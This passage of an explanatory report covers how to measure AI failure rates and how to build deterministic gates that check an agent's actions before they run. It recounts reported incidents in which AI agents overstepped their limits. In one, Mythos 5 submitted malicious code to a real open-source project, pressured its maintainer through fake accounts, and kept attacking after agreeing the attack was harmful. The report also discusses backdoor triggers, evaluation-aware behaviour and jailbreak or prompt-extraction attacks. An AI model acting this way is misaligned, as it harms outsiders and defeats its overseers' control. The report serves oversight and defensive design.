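To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been badly wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

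In most of these experiments, "harm" meant the model producing one fixed sentence of instructions, because a tester can compute that sentence's probability directly. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error there was only a factor of about 1.5.

This helps with the problem of scale, but not with forgers who change their methods. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and Angell and colleagues assume the same in their forecasts for reworded requests. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would help the company notice that the worst invoices were getting worse, but only once the new kind of invoice had begun to arrive.

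### Trials that depend on one another

Collecting 3,000 forgeries is slow, so the auditor might instead take 30 and have software make 100 variants of each, with different names and amounts. If the assistant treats all the variants of a forgery alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the 95% limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, not 0.1%.

Counting failures requires the same care. In July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted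 Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI warned against treating them as 19 independent breaches, because they belonged to a few related chains of behaviour and a single Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of them.

It makes more sense to count runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports 9 runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 10% to 36%. Even this interval assumes that the runs did not affect one another, which is hard to guarantee when the agents share the open internet. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that four Mythos 5 runs independently used public services to make attack tools on their own machines reachable from the internet. This is better evidence of a general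 tendency than four such actions by one agent would be.

### Errors over a 50-step task

Dependence matters even more when a model acts as an agent, because each step builds on the ones before. Suppose the company has the assistant close the monthly accounts in 50 steps, and a test of isolated steps finds that it gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

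$$1-(1-0.01)^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

To bring this below 1%, the company would need an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 per step.

But the same test result could come from very different patterns of errors. The errors might all fall in the 1% of months when a misleading document throws off every step. Or one error might lead to more, because the assistant relies on its own earlier work. It might go wrong 1% of the time after a correct step but 90% of the time after a wrong one.

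| Pattern of errors | At least one wrong step | Average number of wrong steps | First three steps all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39.5% | 0.5 | 1 in a million |
| All together | 1% | 0.5 | 1 in 100 |
| Snowballing | 39.5% | 3.8 | about 1 in 120 |

Correlation between errors can help, because if they all come together, 99% of months are free of them. But it undermines any argument that the assistant will catch its own mistakes. For a forged invoice to succeed, the assistant may have to accept the changed bank account, overlook a mismatch with the purchase order, and approve the payment in a final check. Multiplying the three error rates gives a probability of one in a million. If each error makes the next more likely, the actual probability is more than 8,000 times as high.

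Anthropic found something like snowballing when it investigated the July incident. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. When the intended methods failed, it wrongly concluded that a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub was part of the exercise, and it submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer rejected the code, the model used fake accounts to pressure them, but they refused again.

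When Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode many times, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, according to Infobae. This fell to 13% when the researchers first edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5%. Anthropic called this "momentum", because the model treated its own progress notes as proof that the plan was sound. If the model had had the same 17% chance of stopping, independently, at each of ten later decisions, it would have stopped about 84% of the time.

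### Judges that miss the same mistakes

The auditor also needs a reliable way to tell which decisions are wrong. If a judge spots only half of the wrong payments, $n$ tests with no failures found support an upper limit on the failure rate of about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$. This correction is easy if the auditor knows what share of wrong payments the judge misses and that share stays the same.

The share of mistakes that the judge misses will rise if the developer also uses the judge to improve the assistant. Suppose the assistant wrongly pays 1% of suspicious invoices. The judge, another language model, catches half of these mistakes and misses the other half because the assistant's explanation misleads it. The developer adjusts the assistant until the judge finds nothing wrong. This removes the mistakes the judge could catch, but the assistant still wrongly pays 0.5% of the invoices. The judge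 then finds no mistakes in a test on 10,000 invoices, which gives an upper limit of 0.03%, about a seventeenth of the true rate. Doubling the limit no longer corrects for the mistakes the judge misses, because it now misses all of them.

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, identifies a general form of this problem in training methods meant to keep the probability of breaking a rule below a set limit, with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. Developers often use proxy data, such as the verdicts of a trained evaluator or feedback inferred from other evidence, which can introduce dependencies that violate those assumptions. A system can then appear certified while still breaking the rule too often. The paper brings a broad family of these methods into one proof framework and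 derives conditions sufficient to make the certification valid again.

The payment company's simplest remedy is to have people check a random sample of decisions that were not used to build the assistant or the judge. If they check 600 and find no mistakes, the failure rate is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. But lowering this limit requires more human checks, which are expensive.

In July 2026, AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its cyber tests. Its researchers refined this judge to reduce false alarms and compared its output with examples of cheating that people had identified. They still rightly presented the results as lower bounds, because the judge might have missed some cases.

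### A different model, or the same one with more time

A measured failure rate applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Anthropic also replayed the July incident with Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and an internal research model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that these models started the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. The newer models behaved better in this case. However, AISI found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software it relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

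The failure rate can also change even if the model's weights stay the same. AISI has shown that agents can do more when testers raise the usual cap on computing power. In a simulated comparison in its technical report on the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle. The report notes that the model's attack rates might have been higher in longer tests. If the payment company lets its assistant work for longer on difficult invoices after the audit, the auditor should test it again.

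### Behaviour that differs between test and use

A model may be able to tell a test from real work because the two can look different. In 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred a human operator's identity, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly such a difference could mislead a tester who sees only a model's outputs. Imagine two assistants, one of them safe. The other is identical except on certain inputs, called triggers, where it misbehaves. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of triggers among the test inputs and $\delta$ their larger share in real use. Let $L$ be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The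 tester runs $m$ random tests and then estimates the average harm in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the assistants is no smaller than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The tests miss every trigger with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. When they do, the tester cannot distinguish the two assistants and must use the same estimate for both. Their true levels of harm differ by at least $\delta L$, so the estimate is off by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them. The proof uses only $\delta L/4$, so the formula is conservative.

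Suppose the trigger is a detail that appears in 1 in 100,000 test invoices but 1 in 10 real ones, and the unsafe assistant always pays when it is there. After 3,000 tests, the formula gives an error of at least 2.4 percentage points, even though the rule of three had put the failure rate below 0.1%. The auditor would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once.

The unsafe assistant need not recognise tests or intend to deceive anyone. In one of Srivastava's examples, the makers of a self-driving car tested it on very few snowy roads, but its owner lives where it snows constantly. In cases like this, the theorem quantifies the familiar problem of inputs in use differing from those in testing.

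A good auditor would choose tests that seem likely to expose a fault, not run them at random. For a tester who picks each question in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a different bound:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This expression contains $\varepsilon$ where the other had $\delta$. The proof places the triggers at random, so no choice of questions can find them more reliably than chance, but this also makes them, on average, as rare in use as in testing. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error is only about 2 in a million, which would matter little to the company.

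Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers both hard to find and common in use. The unsafe model misbehaves only when an input contains a code that matches the rest of the input according to a hidden formula. Someone with the secret key can add a valid code to every input, so $\delta$ is 1, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of guessing one. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also fails if the tester can compute the hidden formula, since they could then choose any code and work out the input that goes with it.

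These are worst cases. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The main results also assume that the unsafe model gives no hint of its nature on any other input, and that the tester cannot look inside the model or sample real traffic. With access to both, the tester could use a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity for signs of the trigger. If a probe is right 90% of the time on triggers and on other inputs, and it flags 14% of real invoices, the estimated share of triggers is

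$$\frac{0.14-(1-0.9)}{0.9+0.9-1} = 5\%$$

The difficulty lies in building a probe that accurate for a trigger nobody has identified.

AISI's replay of the July incident, published on 23 October 2026, found a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote about attacking and what it did. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. The model agreed that it would be but attacked anyway, in almost every run according to Infobae. Adding to the summary that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 justified the attack by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, but it never argued that simulated targets were real.

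A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about harm would have judged it far too favourably. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's replay, in which a warning cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%. But the two teams edited the model's notes differently, as Anthropic's warning was about harm and AISI's edit was about who the target was. Both results may therefore be right, but if so, a few lines in the notes can greatly change the measured rate.

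Neither replay measures how often Mythos 5 would attack anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release models would have blocked the behaviour immediately. AISI notes that its analysis covers only cybersecurity tests, and that models may act differently when they have information that a situation is simulated. The results could therefore overstate the danger in real work. But a model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones because it has been misinformed. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

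### Refuting claims and comparing models

A measured rate can be a poor guide to next year and still be enough to refute a claim. If a supplier says that its agent never attacks outsiders, one attack in a test disproves the claim, as long as the claim covers the test conditions. Numerical claims can fail in the same way. Suppose the supplier of the payment assistant claims that it wrongly pays at most 1 in 1,000 of the company's suspicious invoices. The auditor draws 1,000 of them at random and finds five wrong payments. If the claim were true, fewer than 0.4% of such samples would contain five or more, so the auditor can reject it without predicting next year's invoices. Any wrong payments that the judge missed would strengthen the case against the supplier, though a person should confirm that the five were wrong.

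Comparing two models also demands less of a test than forecasting a failure rate does, because many flaws in the test affect both models. The company could give the same 1,000 invoices to two assistants. If only the first assistant fails on 30 of them and only the second fails on another 10, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 450 tests between equally good assistants. The company would then have a reason to prefer the second assistant, even though the invoices may not resemble next year's.

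Two models' failure rates can be compared only if the models were tested under the same conditions. The Hacker News called the 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol "a count, not a rate", because AISI had not established that it tested the two models in the same way. Even a fair comparison can miss an important difference. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes simulations in which some models cited harm or the limits of the task as their reason for not completing an attack, while others cited practical obstacles. Two models could have the same attack rate in such a test, but the one that stopped because of an obstacle may well attack more often once the obstacle is gone.

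## What makes a trigger explicit and auditable

If the gate on the payment assistant works, any payment over £5,000 needs a clerk's approval, however often the model requests such payments and however little the test invoices resembled the real ones. The limit therefore doesn't rest on any measured failure rate. This holds only if the model can't produce or imitate the approval. Companies use the word "gate" for anything from a sentence in a model's instructions to a cryptographic signature, and many of these don't meet that condition.

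A gate needs a trigger that meets five conditions, and an auditor can test each of them:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Stated in advance | Two people apply the written rule to the same request separately and reach the same decision |
| Decided outside the model | Swap the model for another one, and the gate still opens for the same requests and approvals |
| Not forgeable by text | Let an attacker write every word the model reads and writes, and the gate still needs a genuine approval |
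| Fail-closed | Unplug the approval service or fill up the log, and large payments stop |
| Recorded | Give an outsider the log and the bank statement, and every large payment matches one valid approval |

A design can meet some of these conditions and still be useless. Suppose software releases a large payment whenever the word "approved" appears in the model's text. The rule is fixed in advance, and ordinary software applies it outside the model, but a forger can still trigger the payment with an invoice that gets the model to write that word.

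A gate that meets all five conditions computes a function

$$d = \sigma(a, c) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

where $a$ is the action that the model's text requests and $c$ is everything else the gate consults, such as the clerk's approval and the list of approved accounts. The model chooses $a$ but has no influence over $c$. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the resulting guarantee as a theorem. If engineers implement $\sigma$ correctly and every action has to pass through it, no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action that $\sigma$ denies. This is almost true by definition, but it spares the auditor from estimating how often the model will ask for a forbidden payment.

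### The reference monitor

The idea comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Many of these people wrote their own programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel concluded that no commercial system could withstand a user who deliberately attacked it from the inside. The panel proposed building new systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device. The monitor looks up each attempt in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each entry lists what to allow, such as reading a file but not changing it.

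Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off.
- It must run every time. If some programs can skip the check, security depends on those programs too, and they have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

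The Honeywell 635, a computer of the time, failed all three requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was doing work for a user. Even if the whole operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Several teams of testers had already broken into it. The payment gate's single line of code is easily small enough to analyse, but a language model with billions of weights is too large to serve as its own monitor.

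Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions: the system identifies its users correctly, someone protects the machines and communication lines, and the hardware works. A thief with the clerk's password would therefore get a forged invoice through even a perfect monitor.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for mechanisms of this kind. One is that a system should refuse access by default and grant it only where a rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people's mistakes are then noticed sooner. If a clerk forgets to put a genuine supplier on a list of approved accounts, the supplier soon complains. If the company instead keeps a list of blocked accounts and the clerk forgets to add a fraudster, nobody notices until the fraudster has taken the money.

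Another principle is to check authority on every access and distrust shortcuts that reuse an earlier result. A gate that stores the clerk's March approval of a supplier may still pay that supplier after the clerk has withdrawn the approval. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designs to be public, with security resting on keys that are easy to protect and replace. An outside auditor can then examine the whole mechanism without weakening it.

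### Interlocks and nuclear locks

Factories have long used physical gates called interlocks. A metal press may have a guard door with a switch that lets current reach the motor only while the door is shut. If the wire to the switch breaks, the press loses power and stops, which makes the interlock fail-closed. A common weakness is that a worker in a hurry can tape the switch down.

Nuclear weapons contain more elaborate versions. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, describes a switch called a stronglink, which isolates the parts needed for a detonation from electrical energy. It lets energy through only after receiving a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which its designers chose to be unlike anything lightning or static electricity could produce. Any other pattern locks the switch in a safe position. Each firing system has two stronglinks. A person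 has to enter the pattern for one, and the weapon must not store it. The pattern for the other usually comes from sensors that detect the weapon's expected flight path.

A history of nuclear locks hosted by Columbia University quotes an explanation of why there are two. Analysis and tests give confidence that one stronglink will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents, but the safety requirement is 1 in a million. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

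$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Multiplying the two stronglinks' failure probabilities is valid only if the same fault can't defeat both, so they use different patterns. Two clerks would not provide this protection if the same forged covering note fooled them both.

Stronglinks guard against accidents, and their patterns are usually not secret. A different device, the permissive action link, is meant to stop deliberate misuse by preventing anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. It was developed because of worries about American weapons on allied bases. Inspectors found a German or Turkish aircraft (accounts differ) ready for take-off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to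 leave without permission, and one of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Early links were three-digit combination locks. Engineers later lengthened the code so that two people could each hold half, and added a limit on wrong guesses. They worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing the code, so they buried the lock deep inside the weapon and designed the weapon to disable itself permanently if anyone tampered with it. This is Anderson's requirement that the check must always run, applied to hardware.

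A well-designed lock can still have a code that is easy to guess. According to the same history, the unlock code at missile silos in the United States was at one time 00000000. The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code to enable a missile.

People can also be part of the gate. Under the two-person rule, at least two cleared people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same arrangement for computers, because when a lock needs two separate keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

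### Two other meanings of "trigger"

In research on backdoors, a trigger is a hidden phrase or pattern that makes a model misbehave, as in Srivastava's example of the unsafe assistant. The worry dates back at least to 1972, when Anderson warned in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that a programmer could plant a "trap door" in an application and an accomplice could later open it by typing a unique string of characters. A backdoor's trigger can be as precise as a gate's, but the system's owner doesn't know it exists, the compromised program itself determines when to respond, and anyone who learns the phrase can use it without leaving a record that points to the cause.

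Companies also use the word for a level of capability that obliges them to add safeguards. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls such promises "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, such as being able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have certain protections in place or delay release or further development until it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published such policies by then.

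A capability threshold applies to a whole model, and reaching it requires people to act but does not lock anything automatically. It also depends on evaluations, which can miss an ability that the model may show when testers prompt it differently or give it more tools. The primer therefore suggests leaving a buffer and acting when tests show that a model is getting close. The payment gate needs no buffer because the amount of each payment is known exactly, so the gate can tell that £4,999 is under the limit and £5,001 is over it.

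### Six candidates for a trigger

The five conditions separate designs that can look much alike to a customer:

| Proposed trigger | Stated in advance | Outside the model | Not forgeable by text | Fail-closed | Openings checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Secret phrase that the model checks | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Harm classifier | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
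| Signed, expiring token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk clicking "approve" | If there is a written rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | The click, but not the reason for it |
| Plan that the model writes first | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

**A rule in the system prompt** might tell the model never to pay more than £5,000 without approval. The system prompt is the text that a company places before every request. The model receives this text and the invoice as one stream of tokens. Even the markers that label the company's text are tokens, which a forger may be able to copy. Bhattarai and Vu argue that if a system tells instructions from data only by their content, there is some attacker's text that it has a nonzero probability of treating as an instruction.

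They only sketch a proof, and a probability "above zero" can still be tiny. A thief's chance of guessing a 128-bit key is also above zero, but it is known to be about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> per guess, while nobody can calculate the chance that a well-written invoice will fool the model.

If the trigger is a **secret phrase** and the model checks it, an attacker can try to extract the phrase or persuade the model to continue without it. *AuditPlan* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) found that a small model without the paper's training revealed protected text in response to about 5% of prompts designed to extract it. If ordinary software checks the phrase, it is a password and works for as long as it stays secret. But it does not specify which payment the clerk has approved, so anyone who sees it once can use it for a different payment.

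A **harm classifier** is a separate model that labels requests as harmful or harmless, so the decision is made outside the main model. But it learned the distinction from examples, and an attacker can search for wording that gets a harmful request labelled harmless. It also works by exclusion, allowing any request it doesn't flag, which is the approach Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. The software can refuse everything if the classifier crashes, but the gate still opens when the classifier fails to recognise an attack.

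One possible trigger is a **signed, expiring token**. After checking an invoice, the clerk uses a private key to sign a short message containing the amount, the account and an expiry time. The gate verifies the signature and rejects the message if it has been changed. The model can pass the token along but cannot make one. This meets all five conditions as long as the key is safe and the gate accepts each token only once, although the clerk may still have been wrong about the invoice.

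**A person clicking "approve".** The click comes from outside the model, but the model may influence it. If the clerk's screen shows the model's summary of the invoice, a forger who fools the model has a good chance of fooling the clerk. The screen should instead show the account number from the payment order next to the one the company used last month. It also helps to give the clerk a written rule whose use an auditor can check. For example, "phone the supplier on the number already on file" can leave a call record, unlike "approve if satisfied". Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and they valued prescripts for bringing in human judgement.

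Jampani and colleagues train a model to write a short, structured plan before each answer. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to get round the model's safety training) or an attempt to extract protected text. It also commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting, and lists constraints on the answer. Software logs the plan and removes it before the user sees the answer.

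Training starts with 1,500 example prompts and continues with reinforcement learning on another 1,000. The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong plan | −0.5 | 0 |

A model that refuses everything without recognising the threat therefore scores badly. On a model with 3 billion parameters, this method cut the success rate of attacks to 11.6%, compared with 24.0% when the reward added separate scores for the plan and the answer. Wrongful refusals of ordinary requests fell from 11% to 2%.

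The plan is a useful record for finding out why a model failed, but it is a poor trigger. It identified the threat only 72% of the time, and the answer matched the plan's stated action only 80% of the time. Jampani and colleagues suggest adding software that substitutes a standard refusal when the two conflict, but this would not help when the model labels an attack as benign and then answers it. The reward may encourage that combination, because an unsafe answer loses 2 points if the plan is correct and none if it is wrong, though other parts of the reward may offset this.

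Jampani and colleagues also suggest refusing whenever the software can't read the plan, which would make the design fail-closed in that respect. But about 17% of the plans were malformed, so if malformed plans were equally common for all kinds of request, the system would refuse about one ordinary request in six. They do not claim that the plan faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer, and they present it as one layer of protection among several.

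### What the record must hold

An auditor who reviews a payment wants to know whether the gate followed its rule and why the model asked for the payment. The gate is easy to check because $\sigma$ always gives the same result for the same inputs. The company needs to record the requested payment, the approval, the versions of the rule and the account list, and the gate's decision. An outsider can then recompute $\sigma$ for each time the gate opened, and the model's randomness does not affect this check.

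To explain the model's request, the record must also include the full input (with any documents the model looked up), the exact versions of the model and its software, settings such as the temperature, the seed, and the model's original output. The output matters most, because a rerun may not reproduce it. An auditor who reran the model with fresh seeds would usually miss a payment that had a 1 in 63 chance, and might wrongly conclude that the log is false. Replaying the recorded seed works only on a deterministic server that still has the old model.

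An auditor who has the output and the model's weights can also compute how probable the recorded answer was, without needing the seed. This shows whether "pay" was an unlikely draw or the answer the model would usually give.

The record must also be hard to alter. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that logs could replace prevention, because a clever attacker inside a computer can erase the traces. One modern remedy is to link the entries with a cryptographic hash function $H$:

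$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the $n$th entry and $h_n$ is a short code that depends on it and on every earlier entry. Changing an old entry changes all the later codes. An insider could recompute the whole chain, so the company should send the latest code each day to an outsider, who can then detect any rewriting of earlier entries.

A chain of codes can't reveal a payment that was never logged. The gate should therefore write its log entry before it releases the money, and block the payment if it can't. The auditor can then compare the log with the bank statement. If the log shows 212 large payments in a month and the bank shows 213, one of them bypassed the gate.

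### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support monitoring by the provider after the system goes on sale and by the organisations that use it.

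The Article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Recording the model version seems necessary for spotting a substantial modification, but the Article does not mention versions, settings or seeds. It also does not require protection against tampering.

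According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months would be too short for a company that discovers in December that it paid a forged invoice in March.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery. Paying suppliers' invoices is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, so the payment company would be keeping such records voluntarily.

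## Gates on actions: a checker outside the model

To put a gate between the payment assistant and the bank, the company needs ordinary software that can judge the model's requests, but such software is bad at judging free text. Bhattarai and Vu therefore have the model fill in a fixed form, and a separate program decides whether to carry out the request. They call this design a Command Gate.

### Propose, decide, execute

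The company first lists every type of action the assistant may request, such as paying an invoice or holding it. For each type it names the parameters, such as an account and an amount, and gives each one a data type, so that an amount has to be a number. It then writes the rules for allowing each action. Bhattarai and Vu write the whole specification as

$$\mathcal{F} = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{P}, \sigma)$$

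where $\mathcal{A}$ is the finite list of action types, $\mathcal{T}$ the data types, $\mathcal{P}$ the policy rules, and $\sigma$ the function that applies the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Each action then takes three steps:

- Propose: the model writes a request in the fixed format, using an action type from the list.
- Decide: a policy checker computes $\sigma$ from the request and from facts that the model cannot change, such as which accounts the company has approved. The checker contains no language model.
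- Execute: if the answer is "allow", a piece of trusted software called an adapter turns the request into a real instruction to the bank. The model never writes that instruction itself.

The theorem rules out both the actions that $\sigma$ denies and any action whose type is not on the list, so the company does not have to anticipate everything a model might try. For example, if nobody put "change a supplier's bank details" on the list, the assistant cannot do it.

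The theorem assumes that the checker is deterministic, works correctly and handles every action. If the assistant can also reach the bank through a logged-in web browser, the theorem does not apply to that route. The company also has to trust the software around the checker, including the adapter, the log and the program that reads the form. An adapter that confused pence with pounds would send a hundred times the approved amount, even though the checker decided correctly.

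The theorem also does not cover harm done through permitted actions. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish overall safety from authorisation security, which means preventing actions that the policy forbids. Someone with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one. They concede that no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary series of actions is safe, so a gate can only enforce rules that people have written.

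Bhattarai and Vu propose that a good gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate requests, reduce task success by less than 10%, and typically decide in under 50 milliseconds. They report no measurements, so the evidence has to come from other work.

### A policy for the payment assistant

The payment company's list could be very short:

| Action | Parameters | Allowed when |
|---|---|---|
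| Hold | Invoice number; a reason from a fixed list | Always |
| Ask | Invoice number; a question of up to 500 characters | Always, but the question goes only to the company's clerks |
| Pay | Invoice number; account; amount as a positive whole number of pence | The payment rule below holds |

For a request to pay invoice $i$ by sending $m$ pence to account $a$, the rule is

$$\sigma = \text{allow} \iff i \in U \;\wedge\; a \in L \;\wedge\; \big(m \le 500{,}000 \;\vee\; K(i,a,m)\big)$$

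Here $U$ is the set of unpaid invoices and $L$ the list of approved accounts. $K(i,a,m)$ is true if a clerk has signed a token for exactly this invoice, account and amount, and the token has neither expired nor been used. The gate denies everything else, including any request that causes an error.

Suppose the model makes three proposals:

| Proposal | Invoice unpaid | Account on list | £5,000 or less, or token | Decision |
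|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £3,200 to a supplier's "new" account | yes | no | yes | deny |
| Pay £18,000 to an approved account | yes | yes | no | deny |
| Pay £4,000 to an approved account for goods that never arrived | yes | yes | yes | allow |

The £3,200 request comes from a forged invoice. The gate denies it no matter how convincing the covering note is, and regardless of whether such forgeries fool the model once in 63 times or every time.

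The £18,000 request is genuine, and it goes to a clerk after the gate denies it. Once the clerk has checked the invoice and signed a token, the same request succeeds. If the model then submitted a request for £18,500, the token would not match it and the gate would deny the payment.

The gate follows its policy on the £4,000 request too, and the company loses the money. The company could add a rule that requires a delivery record for each invoice, and another that limits the total sent to any account in a month, since many small payments can add up to a large sum. Each new rule needs a reliable record that the model cannot alter, and some invoices have no such record. A delivery note can show that paper arrived, for example, but it is hard to document that a consultant's advice was worth paying for.

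### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents with frameworks, software libraries that connect a model to its tools, rather than writing this machinery from scratch. In June 2026, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit of the payments company Stripe.

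All three let the developer choose which tools or actions the model could use, but none checked by default whether the values in a particular request were permitted. If a developer gives the model a tool for changing a payout account, a well-formed request to switch to a thief's account goes through. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its genuine authority.

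Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a mock payment system. LangChain's default code carried out a request to send payouts to an attacker's account. The same request failed when it passed through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the purpose. ScopeGate allows a request only if all of these hold:

- the tool appears in the policy;
- restricted values, such as accounts, are on an approved list;
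- any amount of money is within a ceiling;
- the request has a key that prevents the system from carrying it out twice, where the policy demands one.

The payment company's rule has nearly the same structure. Mellafe Zuvic adds the condition that nothing in the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the company let the assistant suggest additions to the approved list and a script accepted them, a forger could get an account onto the list and then send the invoice.

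ScopeGate denied all 48 hand-written attempts to get past it, but an earlier version had failed on one of them. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for undefined results, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. The earlier version denied a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling, so it let this value through. The corrected version applies Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default to the comparison itself, allowing a payment only if the amount is an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling.

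Mellafe Zuvic also had a language model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model the reason for each denial. The model made 29 unauthorised requests, all of which failed. In a separate test, all ten legitimate requests succeeded. These samples are small, but that is less of a problem for a short deterministic program, which people can read, than it would be for a language model.

Developers can add such a check to any of the three frameworks. The audit found that a company that installs a framework without adding the check has no gate on accounts or amounts, but the audit did not cover software that runs on Stripe's own servers. The company's safety then depends on which model it uses. In a companion test of 27 models in a sandbox, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%.

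### When the model asks anyway

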